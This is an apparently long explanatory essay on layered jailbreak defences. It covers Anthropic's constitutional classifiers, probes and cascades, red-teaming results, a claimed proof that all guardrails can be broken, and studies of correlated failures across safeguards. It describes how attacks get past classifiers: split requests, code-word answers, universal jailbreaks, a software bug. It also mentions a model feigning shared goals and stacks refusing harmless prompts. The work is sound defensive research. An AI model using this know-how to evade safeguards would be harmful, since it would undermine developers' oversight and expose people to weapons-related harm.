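Kang and Li tested R2-Guard on collections of prompts, where a false alarm only lowers a score. When a company puts classifiers around a chat model it sells, each false alarm annoys a customer, and the company pays to run the classifiers on every message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on false alarms and running costs for two generations of such a stack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first in January 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor a year later. In the main tests, both had to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

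### What each layer reads

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without refusal training writes example prompts and answers for each kind of content. Anthropic then adds variants by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. It trains language models to act as classifiers using all of these examples and harmless text. To cover a new danger, developers rewrite the list and generate new examples.

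The two generations use different layers around the chat model, which has its own refusal training.

| Layer | What it reads | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier (2025) | The prompt | The system blocks the prompt |
| Output classifier (2025) | The answer so far, without the prompt | The answer stops partway |
| Exchange classifier (2026) | The prompt, then the answer together with the prompt | The answer stops partway |
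| Probe (2026) | The chat model's internal activations | A second classifier examines the exchange |

After each new piece of text, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. It has to work this way because users see the answer as the model writes it, and the system can't take back what they have already read.

Sharma and colleagues also used the input classifier to block prompts that ask the model to encode its answer. An output classifier can't recognise a harmful answer that it can't decode, so the input classifier covers a known weakness of the output classifier. This is close to the tailored diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommend.

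### Red teaming in 2025

Sharma and colleagues offered red teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

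However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat site, which makes the result much less impressive. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public test held that February. Over seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four participants then got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because participants got automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

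A universal jailbreak matters because it makes the stack fail on many questions at once. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the case where failures are independent, using a process of many steps in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This estimate holds only until someone finds a universal jailbreak, which would get them nearly all ten.

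Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of layers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the red teamers had reworded many questions until they were nearly harmless. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2% and the output classifier to 0.5%.

The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers. If it stops a larger share without the input classifier, the two tend to miss the same attacks. The four rates don't show whether it does, because none of them is for the output classifier without the input classifier.

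### Harm that shows only in the whole exchange

Two further types of attack on the 2025 design revealed a gap between its two classifiers. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text, and the model puts them together. In the other, the model answers in innocent code words, so the answer means little without the prompt. The harm was clear only from the prompt and answer together, but the input classifier checked the prompt and the output classifier checked the answer.

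Giving two checks different evidence usually makes their errors less dependent, as with the camera and the road map. Here it also left each check with too little evidence, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one exchange classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt.

The disguises also hurt the attacker by making the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A stack can thus reduce the harm from attacks it fails to block, though the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

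### A cheap check that decides whether a stronger one looks

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues turned to a cascade. A cheap first check screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger second check, which alone can block them. In its simplest form, a cascade is an all-must-agree rule that saves money by skipping the second check when the first finds nothing suspicious.

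Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful exchanges and raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either check can block an exchange, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. A cascade blocks an exchange only when both checks flag it. Both flag a harmful exchange in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of cases, so the cascade misses 9.75%, almost twice as many as a single check. But it blocks only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of harmless exchanges.

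Designers limit the loss by lowering the first check's threshold, so that it escalates many more exchanges. A false alarm at this stage only leads to a second look. In the table's last two rows, the first check escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and misses only 0.5% of harmful ones. In the final row, the second check is also stricter, so that it misses 2% of harmful exchanges and would block 5% of harmless ones.

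| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges the second check reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 1% | None |
| Any-one-blocks | 0.25% | 1.99% | Almost all |
| Cascade, same thresholds | 9.75% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Cascade, lower first threshold | 5.5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Cascade, both thresholds lower | 2.5% | 0.5% | 10% |

The last arrangement beats a single check on both kinds of error and runs the more compute-intensive second check on only a tenth of the traffic. But this assumes that the two checks' false alarms are independent, which is unlikely. The harmless exchanges that reach the second check will include many ordinary chemistry questions, which it is also most likely to block by mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.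 In the worst case, the first check escalates every harmless exchange that the second would block, and the cascade blocks the full 5%.

To limit misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming. To limit false refusals, they set the second threshold so that the second classifier alone would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. However, the first threshold was chosen using old attacks, so a new attack could still score below it.

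A car that slows for a 30 limit only when its camera and map agree makes the same trade-off. It ignores stray signs but misses a real limit if either source is wrong. The agreement rule would have helped against McAfee's tape, because that attacker wanted the car to act. A jailbreaker wants the classifiers not to act, so under the same rule fooling either one is enough.

The car also has an advantage in that looking up a stored limit takes almost no computation, so it can check both sources every time and treat a disagreement as a warning. In a cascade, the second check runs only on exchanges that the first one flags, so the records don't include the disagreements that would reveal a miss. Developers could recover some of them by also running the second check on a random sample of the exchanges that the first one passed.

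### Replacing the first classifier with a probe

A cascade runs its first check on all traffic and its second only on the share that the first escalates. In the first version that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for over three quarters of the cascade's total.

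A probe almost eliminates that part, because it reuses activations that the chat model computes anyway. It multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score, then averages the score over neighbouring pieces of text so that one odd word can't trigger the probe. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 5.5%, an eighth of the earlier figure.

The probe also changes how the second stage decides. The production version calculates

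final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

and blocks the exchange if the result is above a threshold. Suppose that positive scores indicate harm, the threshold is 1, the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1. The final score is 1.2, so the system blocks an exchange that the classifier would have passed. The second check can no longer overrule a confident probe, and the cascade loses less than a strict agreement rule would. Nothing compensates for a low probe score, though, since the exchange then never reaches the classifier.

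Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe combined with a small classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The combination stopped more attacks than two classifiers together, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This is good evidence that reading activations adds information that reading the text again does not. But the correlation measures how similarly two checks rank all the attacks, not how often both miss the same one. Results on a fixed set of old attacks are also weak evidence of how the probe would perform against someone trying to fool it.

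### Results for the successor

For each system, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows compute relative to the older pair of classifiers, which is set at 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
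|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance. The same calculation for the first and last systems gives about one time in seven. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during testing.

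Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none in the official test of the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside that programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05%, from a trial on live traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. This comparison overstates the improvement from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

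Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the same arrangement for cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that seems related to hacking to a classifier, and the two then decide together. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. After a false alarm, the user therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none, much as a car that uses the lower of two speed limits still shows a limit. This makes strict thresholds easier to accept, and Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for this model. Its classifiers block more harmless defensive work than those of Claude Opus 5, but significantly less than those of its predecessor, Fable 5.

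### What the layers still share

Every classifier in these stacks learned from examples that Anthropic generated from one written policy. If the policy omits a kind of harm, no layer has examples of it. The probe's training labels also came from a classifier of the same type as the others, so the probe could learn that classifier's systematic mistakes. However, Cunningham and colleagues got similar results with labels taken directly from the synthetic data.

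The base models are related too. The prototype's classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Later ones were built mostly from smaller Claude models, which may share training data and blind spots with the larger ones. The probe has no separate model and relies only on the chat model's activations, so it may miss a harmful request if unusual wording makes those activations resemble the ones for a harmless request.

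All the layers ultimately depend on the same text. None of them checks a record outside the attacker's influence, whereas a car can look up a stored speed limit.

The software around the classifiers can be another shared cause of failure. One report from the 2025 red teaming seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifiers had worked. A better classifier would not have prevented the problem, because a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more pieces of text after the output classifier flagged an answer.

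### Defence in depth and shared failure conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue for defence in depth, another name for stacking, because no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. In their example, one technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times that of the single technique. They also argue that it is crucial to know which conditions defeat more than one technique.

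One paper judged seven methods for making AI systems safe, mostly through training, against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The three methods that best fit current practice are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all their failure conditions. Six of the seven methods fail if a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

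Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same ways as other methods. They recommend, for example, combining debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal representations, because each method covers most of the other's weaknesses.

They rightly call the analysis exploratory, because the ratings come from argument rather than tests, and for one method the table and the text are inconsistent about whether deception is a problem. Systems can also share a failure condition without failing on the same inputs, as the cosine fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

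Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their ratings and consider it promising because it differs so much from training. Anthropic's classifiers only partly fit that description, because they are language models trained on examples, like the model they guard, and must also handle attacks unlike anything in their training. Sharma and colleagues tested them on attack styles kept out of the training data, and the guarded model still blocked over 95% of attempts. The classifiers therefore generalise to some new attacks, though the universal jailbreak in the public test shows that determined people can find others that get through.

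### A proof that some prompt gets through

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no stack can be complete. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the work in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The argument has four steps:

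1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence to the front.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For almost every forbidden prompt, it is therefore true that no program this short prints it.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about some particular prompt. A search program could then go through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and print that prompt.
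4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is large, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev's 2025 proof supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the announcement. It shows that a checker can't prove certain facts about how long a program must be to print a prompt. But a guardrail doesn't need those facts to decide whether to block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is useless, but it can't be defeated. The proof would need a further argument to show that some prompt gets through because those facts can't be proved.

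*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states a related limit on screening programs that an AI agent tries to run. If a program's danger depends on its behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A designer can therefore eliminate misses or false alarms, but not both. The result depends on programs whose behaviour no algorithm can predict, so it doesn't directly apply to a chat model that accepts prompts of limited length.

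Experience supports Vassilev's conclusion better than the theorem does, since skilled people have broken most of the stacks described here. But the conclusion is only that a working prompt exists, not how long it takes to find. A combination lock is still useful if a thief would need a month to find the combination. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail after an update.

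Layering doesn't change the theorem, because ten guardrails are still a finite set. It can change how much work an attack takes, which red teaming measures at least roughly. Against the older pair of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every test question, and these took an average of 27 hours each by the red teamers' own count. They report one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

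In the announcement, Vassilev tells NIST that defenders should aim for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constant red teaming, an update for each attack it finds, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, similarly suggests that every change to a model or its prompts should automatically trigger a set of test attacks.

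But attackers can share the work. Vassilev warns that once someone finds a weakness in one company's system, others soon exploit it in any system with the same weakness. A hundred hours of work is a considerable obstacle for one person but a small one for a group that can reuse the result until the developer notices.

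## Seven jailbreak defences measured as one stack

Red teaming showed how long Anthropic's stacks resisted attack as a whole, but not how often two of their layers missed the same attack. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported how often this happened in a stack of seven safeguards. They used two older models with open weights, which anyone can download and attack thousands of times. Most of their results come from Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusal training. They repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

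Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard with its own adaptive search, which they ran three times from different random starting points. For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the search was for a prompt that would pass the safeguard and get a harmful answer. An automated grader judged the answers. In the table of results for Vicuna, attack success is the share of requests for which the search got a harmful answer. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts from the same benchmark and includes the model's own refusals.

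| Safeguard | What it reads | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | The probability of each stretch of the prompt | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Simple statistics on the prompt's tokens (pieces of words) | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
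| Refusal-priming prompt | Nothing; it adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model's answers to several altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | The prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five defences had no detectable effect. Two of those five scored slightly worse than the undefended model, probably because each search for jailbreaks against a safeguard started with prompts that already worked without one and then continued from there.

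### Three questions about shared failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same requests get past both safeguards when an attacker works on each one separately?
- Does the same prompt get past both?
- What gets through when the attacker works on the assembled stack?

The formula for the joint miss rate requires results from testing the safeguards on the same prompts, which separate attacks can't provide. In an invented example, an attacker tries two requests against safeguards A and B, with a separate search for each. Both searches find a prompt that gets past the safeguard for request 1, and neither does for request 2, so A and B miss the same request and phi is 1. The table shows two ways each safeguard might respond to the prompt found against the other.

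| Prompt | A, if the weakness is shared | B, if the weakness is shared | A, if the weaknesses differ | B, if the weaknesses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, found against A | Miss | Miss | Miss | Stop |
| Request 1, found against B | Miss | Miss | Stop | Miss |
| Request 2, best attempt against A | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Request 2, best attempt against B | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

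If A and B share a weakness, phi across the four prompts is still 1. If their weaknesses differ, no prompt passes both, phi is −0.33, and a stack of A and B stops all four. The separate searches give the same result in both cases. Even the shared prompts don't show what happens when the attacker targets the stack, because some other prompt might pass both.

### Two attacks on the same undefended model

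When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately, the fifteen pairs without the guard model had phi values between 0.49 and 0.65. These values may be this high because the safeguards share many weaknesses, but two searches could also succeed on the same requests for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

To check this, they compared the three runs of the search on the undefended model. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.620. Since no safeguard was present, this average shows how strongly two attacks agree just because they use the same method on the same model and requests.

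Only 5 of the 21 safeguard pairs have a phi above 0.620, and the largest excess is 0.026. This is well within the uncertainty, since the three control values span 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for one pair's phi is 0.34 wide. The six pairs that include the guard model all have a phi of 0.11 or below, because the guard model missed so few attacks that there was little to correlate.

In these results, the correlation can't be traced to anything a particular pair of safeguards has in common. That doesn't make the safeguards independent, which would require a phi near 0. For most pairs, the result is unsurprising. If two safeguards have almost no effect, attacking them separately amounts to attacking the undefended model twice, so their phi should be close to the control. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether effective safeguards share weaknesses.

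The control also revealed that the researchers' earlier work had mistakenly used the same random choices in searches against different safeguards. As a result, if two safeguards neither block anything nor change the search, both searches produce the same prompts, and phi measures this duplication.

### How much comes from easy requests

Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so two safeguards can fail on the same request, just as two separately written programs can fail on the same hard input. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easy each request was by how often the search succeeded on it without any safeguard. They then calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation left after removing the part this measure can explain.

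The usual formula shows how this works. If each safeguard's misses have a correlation r with the easiness of a request, then

partial phi = (phi − r²) / (1 − r²).

The average phi among the fifteen pairs without the guard model was 0.585. If r is 0.71, easiness explains about 0.50 of that (r²), leaving 0.085. Dividing this by 1 − r², which is also about 0.50, gives a partial phi of about 0.17. This is close to the reported average of 0.171, which is 71% lower than 0.585.

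The true share may be higher, since a few runs per request give only a rough measure of how easy each request is. A statistical model fitted to all the attempts gives an estimate of 83%. The two probes had the highest partial phi, at 0.27. They take their input from the same network and were trained on the same examples, so a shared weakness would be unsurprising, but the phi estimate is too uncertain to establish one.

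The share also depends on the setting. It was 34% on Llama-2 and 48% on Vicuna with a different search. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the same share for language-model judges that check AI agents' actions, without an adaptive attacker. It ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty was measured and how a miss was defined.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) studies groups of language models that vote on test questions. It reports that several common measures of diversity depend strongly on the models' accuracy, so a group can look diverse when its members only differ in ability. Groups with more shared errors still gained less from voting after adjustment for accuracy.

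### The same prompt at every safeguard

To compare the safeguards on shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all eight searches and gave each prompt to every safeguard. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe both let every prompt through to the model. They therefore had a phi of exactly 1 with each other, which resembles a perfect common-mode failure, but each also had a phi of 1 when compared with using no safeguard.

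Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend including the undefended model in every test of this kind. Without it, a developer might conclude that two checks share a subtle weakness and replace one, when both may simply have thresholds that are too lenient. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

A safeguard can block many prompts but prevent few successful attacks. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, yet the outcomes with and without it correlated at 0.965, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but the outcomes with and without it correlated at 0.520, so it stopped many more attacks that would have succeeded. The useful number for a developer is how many otherwise successful attacks a safeguard prevents, which requires knowing what the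 model does without it.

### Attacking the assembled stack

The table compares four configurations on Vicuna, each attacked directly.

| Configuration | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to detect in 300 attempts. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model would therefore more than triple false refusals and might bring no gain.

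Without the guard model, the stack had an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 65% for its best member, the aggregator, alone. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives 14%, which is far too optimistic. The calculation would be wrong even if the safeguards' effects were independent, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals. If all six safeguards did nothing, each would have an attack success rate of 74%, and multiplying those rates would give 16%. A developer can avoid counting the model's refusals six times by multiplying only the shares of otherwise successful attacks that each safeguard lets through.

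Alotaibi and Ahmed use a better estimate, the share of requests that got past all six safeguards in separate attacks. This estimate is 47%, still 10 points too low. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards directly and found that the estimates for these pairs were 7 to 9 points too low. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

They explain these gaps by interactions between the safeguards. Chance in the search is probably a large part of the explanation, at least for the pairs. Each run against the undefended model succeeds on about 74% of requests, and the runs correlate at 0.62, so two runs both succeed on

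0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. The same estimate applied to two safeguards that do nothing would therefore give 67% instead of 74%, an error of 7 points with no interaction at all. A request that the search misses by bad luck in one run counts as protected, and combining six runs leaves more room for bad luck than combining two.

The direction of the error also changed between versions of the study. The earlier version, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), estimated that 19% of requests would get past the six safeguards, but the direct attack found no prompt that passed them all. The later search starts from prompts that work on the undefended model and keeps refining the ones that a safeguard blocks, which may be why it succeeded where the earlier one failed. When an attack finds no way through a stack, the search may simply have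 stopped too early.

### A guard model and a probe that depend on the attack

The 3% success rate against the guard model comes from one kind of search. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a smaller, different kind of search, which typically tried 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the main one. It got past the guard model on 19% of requests. The guard model classified its prompts as harmless, but often classified those from the main search as jailbreak attempts.

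The guard model seems to have added very little against the smaller search. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of that search's attempts against the guard model failed, but this is close to the 78% that failed with no safeguard. The refusal-priming prompt, which had no detectable effect on the main search, cut the smaller search's success from 22% to 7%. A developer who tested with only one search would therefore rank the two safeguards in the wrong order for the other search. This is a good argument for using both, as with Littlewood and Strigini's intrusion detectors, although the study did not test the two safeguards together.

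The middle-layer probe also did much better in ordinary tests than under attack. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the benchmark, it scores the harmful one higher 93% of the time. At the threshold used in the stack, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the main search on Vicuna, all of which scored well below the threshold.

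The threshold did not carry over to other harmless text either. It blocked about 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set it, but 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble the harmful ones in topic. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful text from harmless, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

These results show that a probe can be accurate on ordinary prompts without being robust. Other probes may still be useful, since Anthropic's red teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in a system that relies on a probe, though that probe was trained on different examples and protects a different model.

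### Why the stack refused more than its parts

Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more that no safeguard had refused alone. This gap was the same in all three runs. Luck in the search can't explain it, because nobody searches for harmless prompts.

The likely cause is that two of the safeguards change what the model does. The refusal-priming prompt adds instructions, and the aggregator replaces the original prompt with altered copies. Together they can make the model refuse a question it would have answered with either one alone. The probes also read different activations because the model is processing different text.

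If the safeguards refused prompts independently, the formula for combined false alarms would give 81%, close to the measured 83%. The agreement is a coincidence, because the safeguards refuse many of the same prompts when tested separately, which lowers their combined total to 60%, and interactions within the stack raise it to 83%. On 400 other harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, the combined total from separate tests was 90%, while the stack refused 99.5%.

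Stacking doesn't always have such hidden drawbacks. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four safeguards for an AI agent's stored memories on harmless conversations. Two never blocked anything, and the other two increased the agent's token use by 1.5% and 3.0%. All four together increased it by 4.5%, exactly the sum. The test detected no loss of accuracy, though it could have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

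These safeguards rarely intervened, so they had few chances to interact. But the safeguard that filters retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions, and a blind review found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Mistakes like these don't lower final accuracy when the answer doesn't depend on the missing memory.

### How far the results extend

Llama-2 shows which of the findings depend on the model.

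| | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without safeguards | 74% | 15% |
| Phi between runs on the undefended model | 0.56 to 0.66 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Share of correlation explained by easy requests | 71% | 34% |
| Attack success against six safeguards, estimated | 47% | 1% |
| Attack success against six safeguards, measured | 57% | 6% |
| Harmless prompts refused without safeguards | 8% | 50% |
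| Harmless prompts refused by all seven | 83% | 100% |

The attack rarely succeeds on Llama-2, so a few requests can change phi a lot, which makes the control too unstable to compare pairs against. After two runs, no pair exceeded the control on either model. After a third run, at least one pair did on each model, so two runs are too few.

None of the 300 attacks on the full stack around Llama-2 succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. But the stack also refused every harmless prompt, so a developer can learn very little from its security.

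Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works best where safeguards are weak. If a safeguard stops nearly everything, there are too few misses to correlate, and a developer would need many more requests or a stronger attack. The same problem would arise with current models, which refuse more reliably than Vicuna. The study also covers only single prompts, not long conversations or instructions hidden in documents, and all the harmful requests come from one benchmark.

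The grading adds further uncertainty. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, most of which the automated grader had found hard to judge, and considered 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Attack success may therefore be somewhat higher than reported. No pair of safeguards exceeded the control under the human labels either, so that conclusion holds. The large difference between 74% and 3% for the guard model against the main search also holds. The ranking of the other pairs by phi is unreliable, and I would not use it to choose safeguards.

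### Tests of other combinations

Other work suggests a well-chosen stack can give strong protection with far fewer false refusals. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, considered 15 safeguards and 19 attacks. They first discarded combinations that made the model's ordinary answers much worse, then tested the rest against five representative attacks. The most protective combination they recommend reduced attack success by 97.4% on average across Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

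The stack also reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer small models. It refused about 8% of harmless prompts near the boundary of what is allowed, while the models alone refused none. Two guard models that read only the prompt reduced attack success by 90% and 85%, with false refusals of 1.2%. Many developers might reasonably accept weaker protection in exchange for fewer false refusals.

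Luo and Han report each reduction relative to the undefended model, which avoids counting the model's own refusals several times. Their figures therefore allow a rough check of whether the defences are independent. The table shows how much of the original attack success remained on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

| Combination | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 9% | 13% |
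| Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 10% | 16% |
| Two guards on prompts, then two on answers | 3% | 5% |

The measured values are about 1.5 to 2 times the expected ones. The comparison is approximate because each figure averages several attacks, and an attack that is strong against every guard raises the measured value even if the guards' errors are otherwise unrelated. Still, each combination clearly performs better than any of its guards alone, unlike the pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked directly.

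Luo and Han used the attacks that worked best on undefended models and did not adapt them to the safeguards. The reductions therefore probably overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker. Luo and Han also chose the best safeguards for each stage before combining the stages. They acknowledge that this could miss interactions, such as a rewritten prompt changing how the guard on the answers responds.

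A strong result for a whole system can also obscure which part produced it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a guard model's refusals separately from those of the chat model behind it. The guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals when it read what the attacker had sent. Its share rose to 99% when the test gave it the plain request behind the disguised one, which no deployed guard would have. When the request arrived in an image, a text-only guard produced none of the refusals.

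In one of the image tests, the system with the text-only guard still refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, but the chat model made all of those refusals. A more compliant model would not provide that protection. With a model that usually answered such requests, attack success was about 60% with or without a text-only guard, and 2% with a guard that could read the image.

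## Pattern rules and language-model judges over agent actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing a database. Developers can check each action before it runs. Yang tested pattern rules, which search an action's text for fixed patterns, and language-model judges on the same actions. These two kinds of check are very different, so if diverse redundancy ever makes misses independent, it should do so for them.

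### The checks and the test cases

The 174 rules belong to AgentTrust, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Yang (2026) introduced it in May. The four judges are GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The rules and the judges both return one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" holds it for a decision by a human or another policy.

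Yang collected verdicts on 1,119 actions, 560 of which the stack should block. The judges did not see the human-written descriptions of these actions, because the descriptions for 126 of the 560 contained a word that gave the threat away. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

### Two pairs with similar miss rates

The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 6 actions (0.105 × 0.105, or 1.1%) would get past both judges. Instead, 29 did, or 5.2%.

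The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 8 actions (0.134 × 0.105, or 1.4%) should get past both. The actual number was 7, or 1.3%.

Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed, while the rules missed 12% of them, close to their usual miss rate. The phi coefficient is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus and −0.02 for the rules and Opus. The correlation is statistically significant for all six pairs of judges but for none of the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge.

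### Equivalent independent layers

Yang turns each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent checks each miss a share g of cases, they all miss a share gⁿ. Solving for n gives

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

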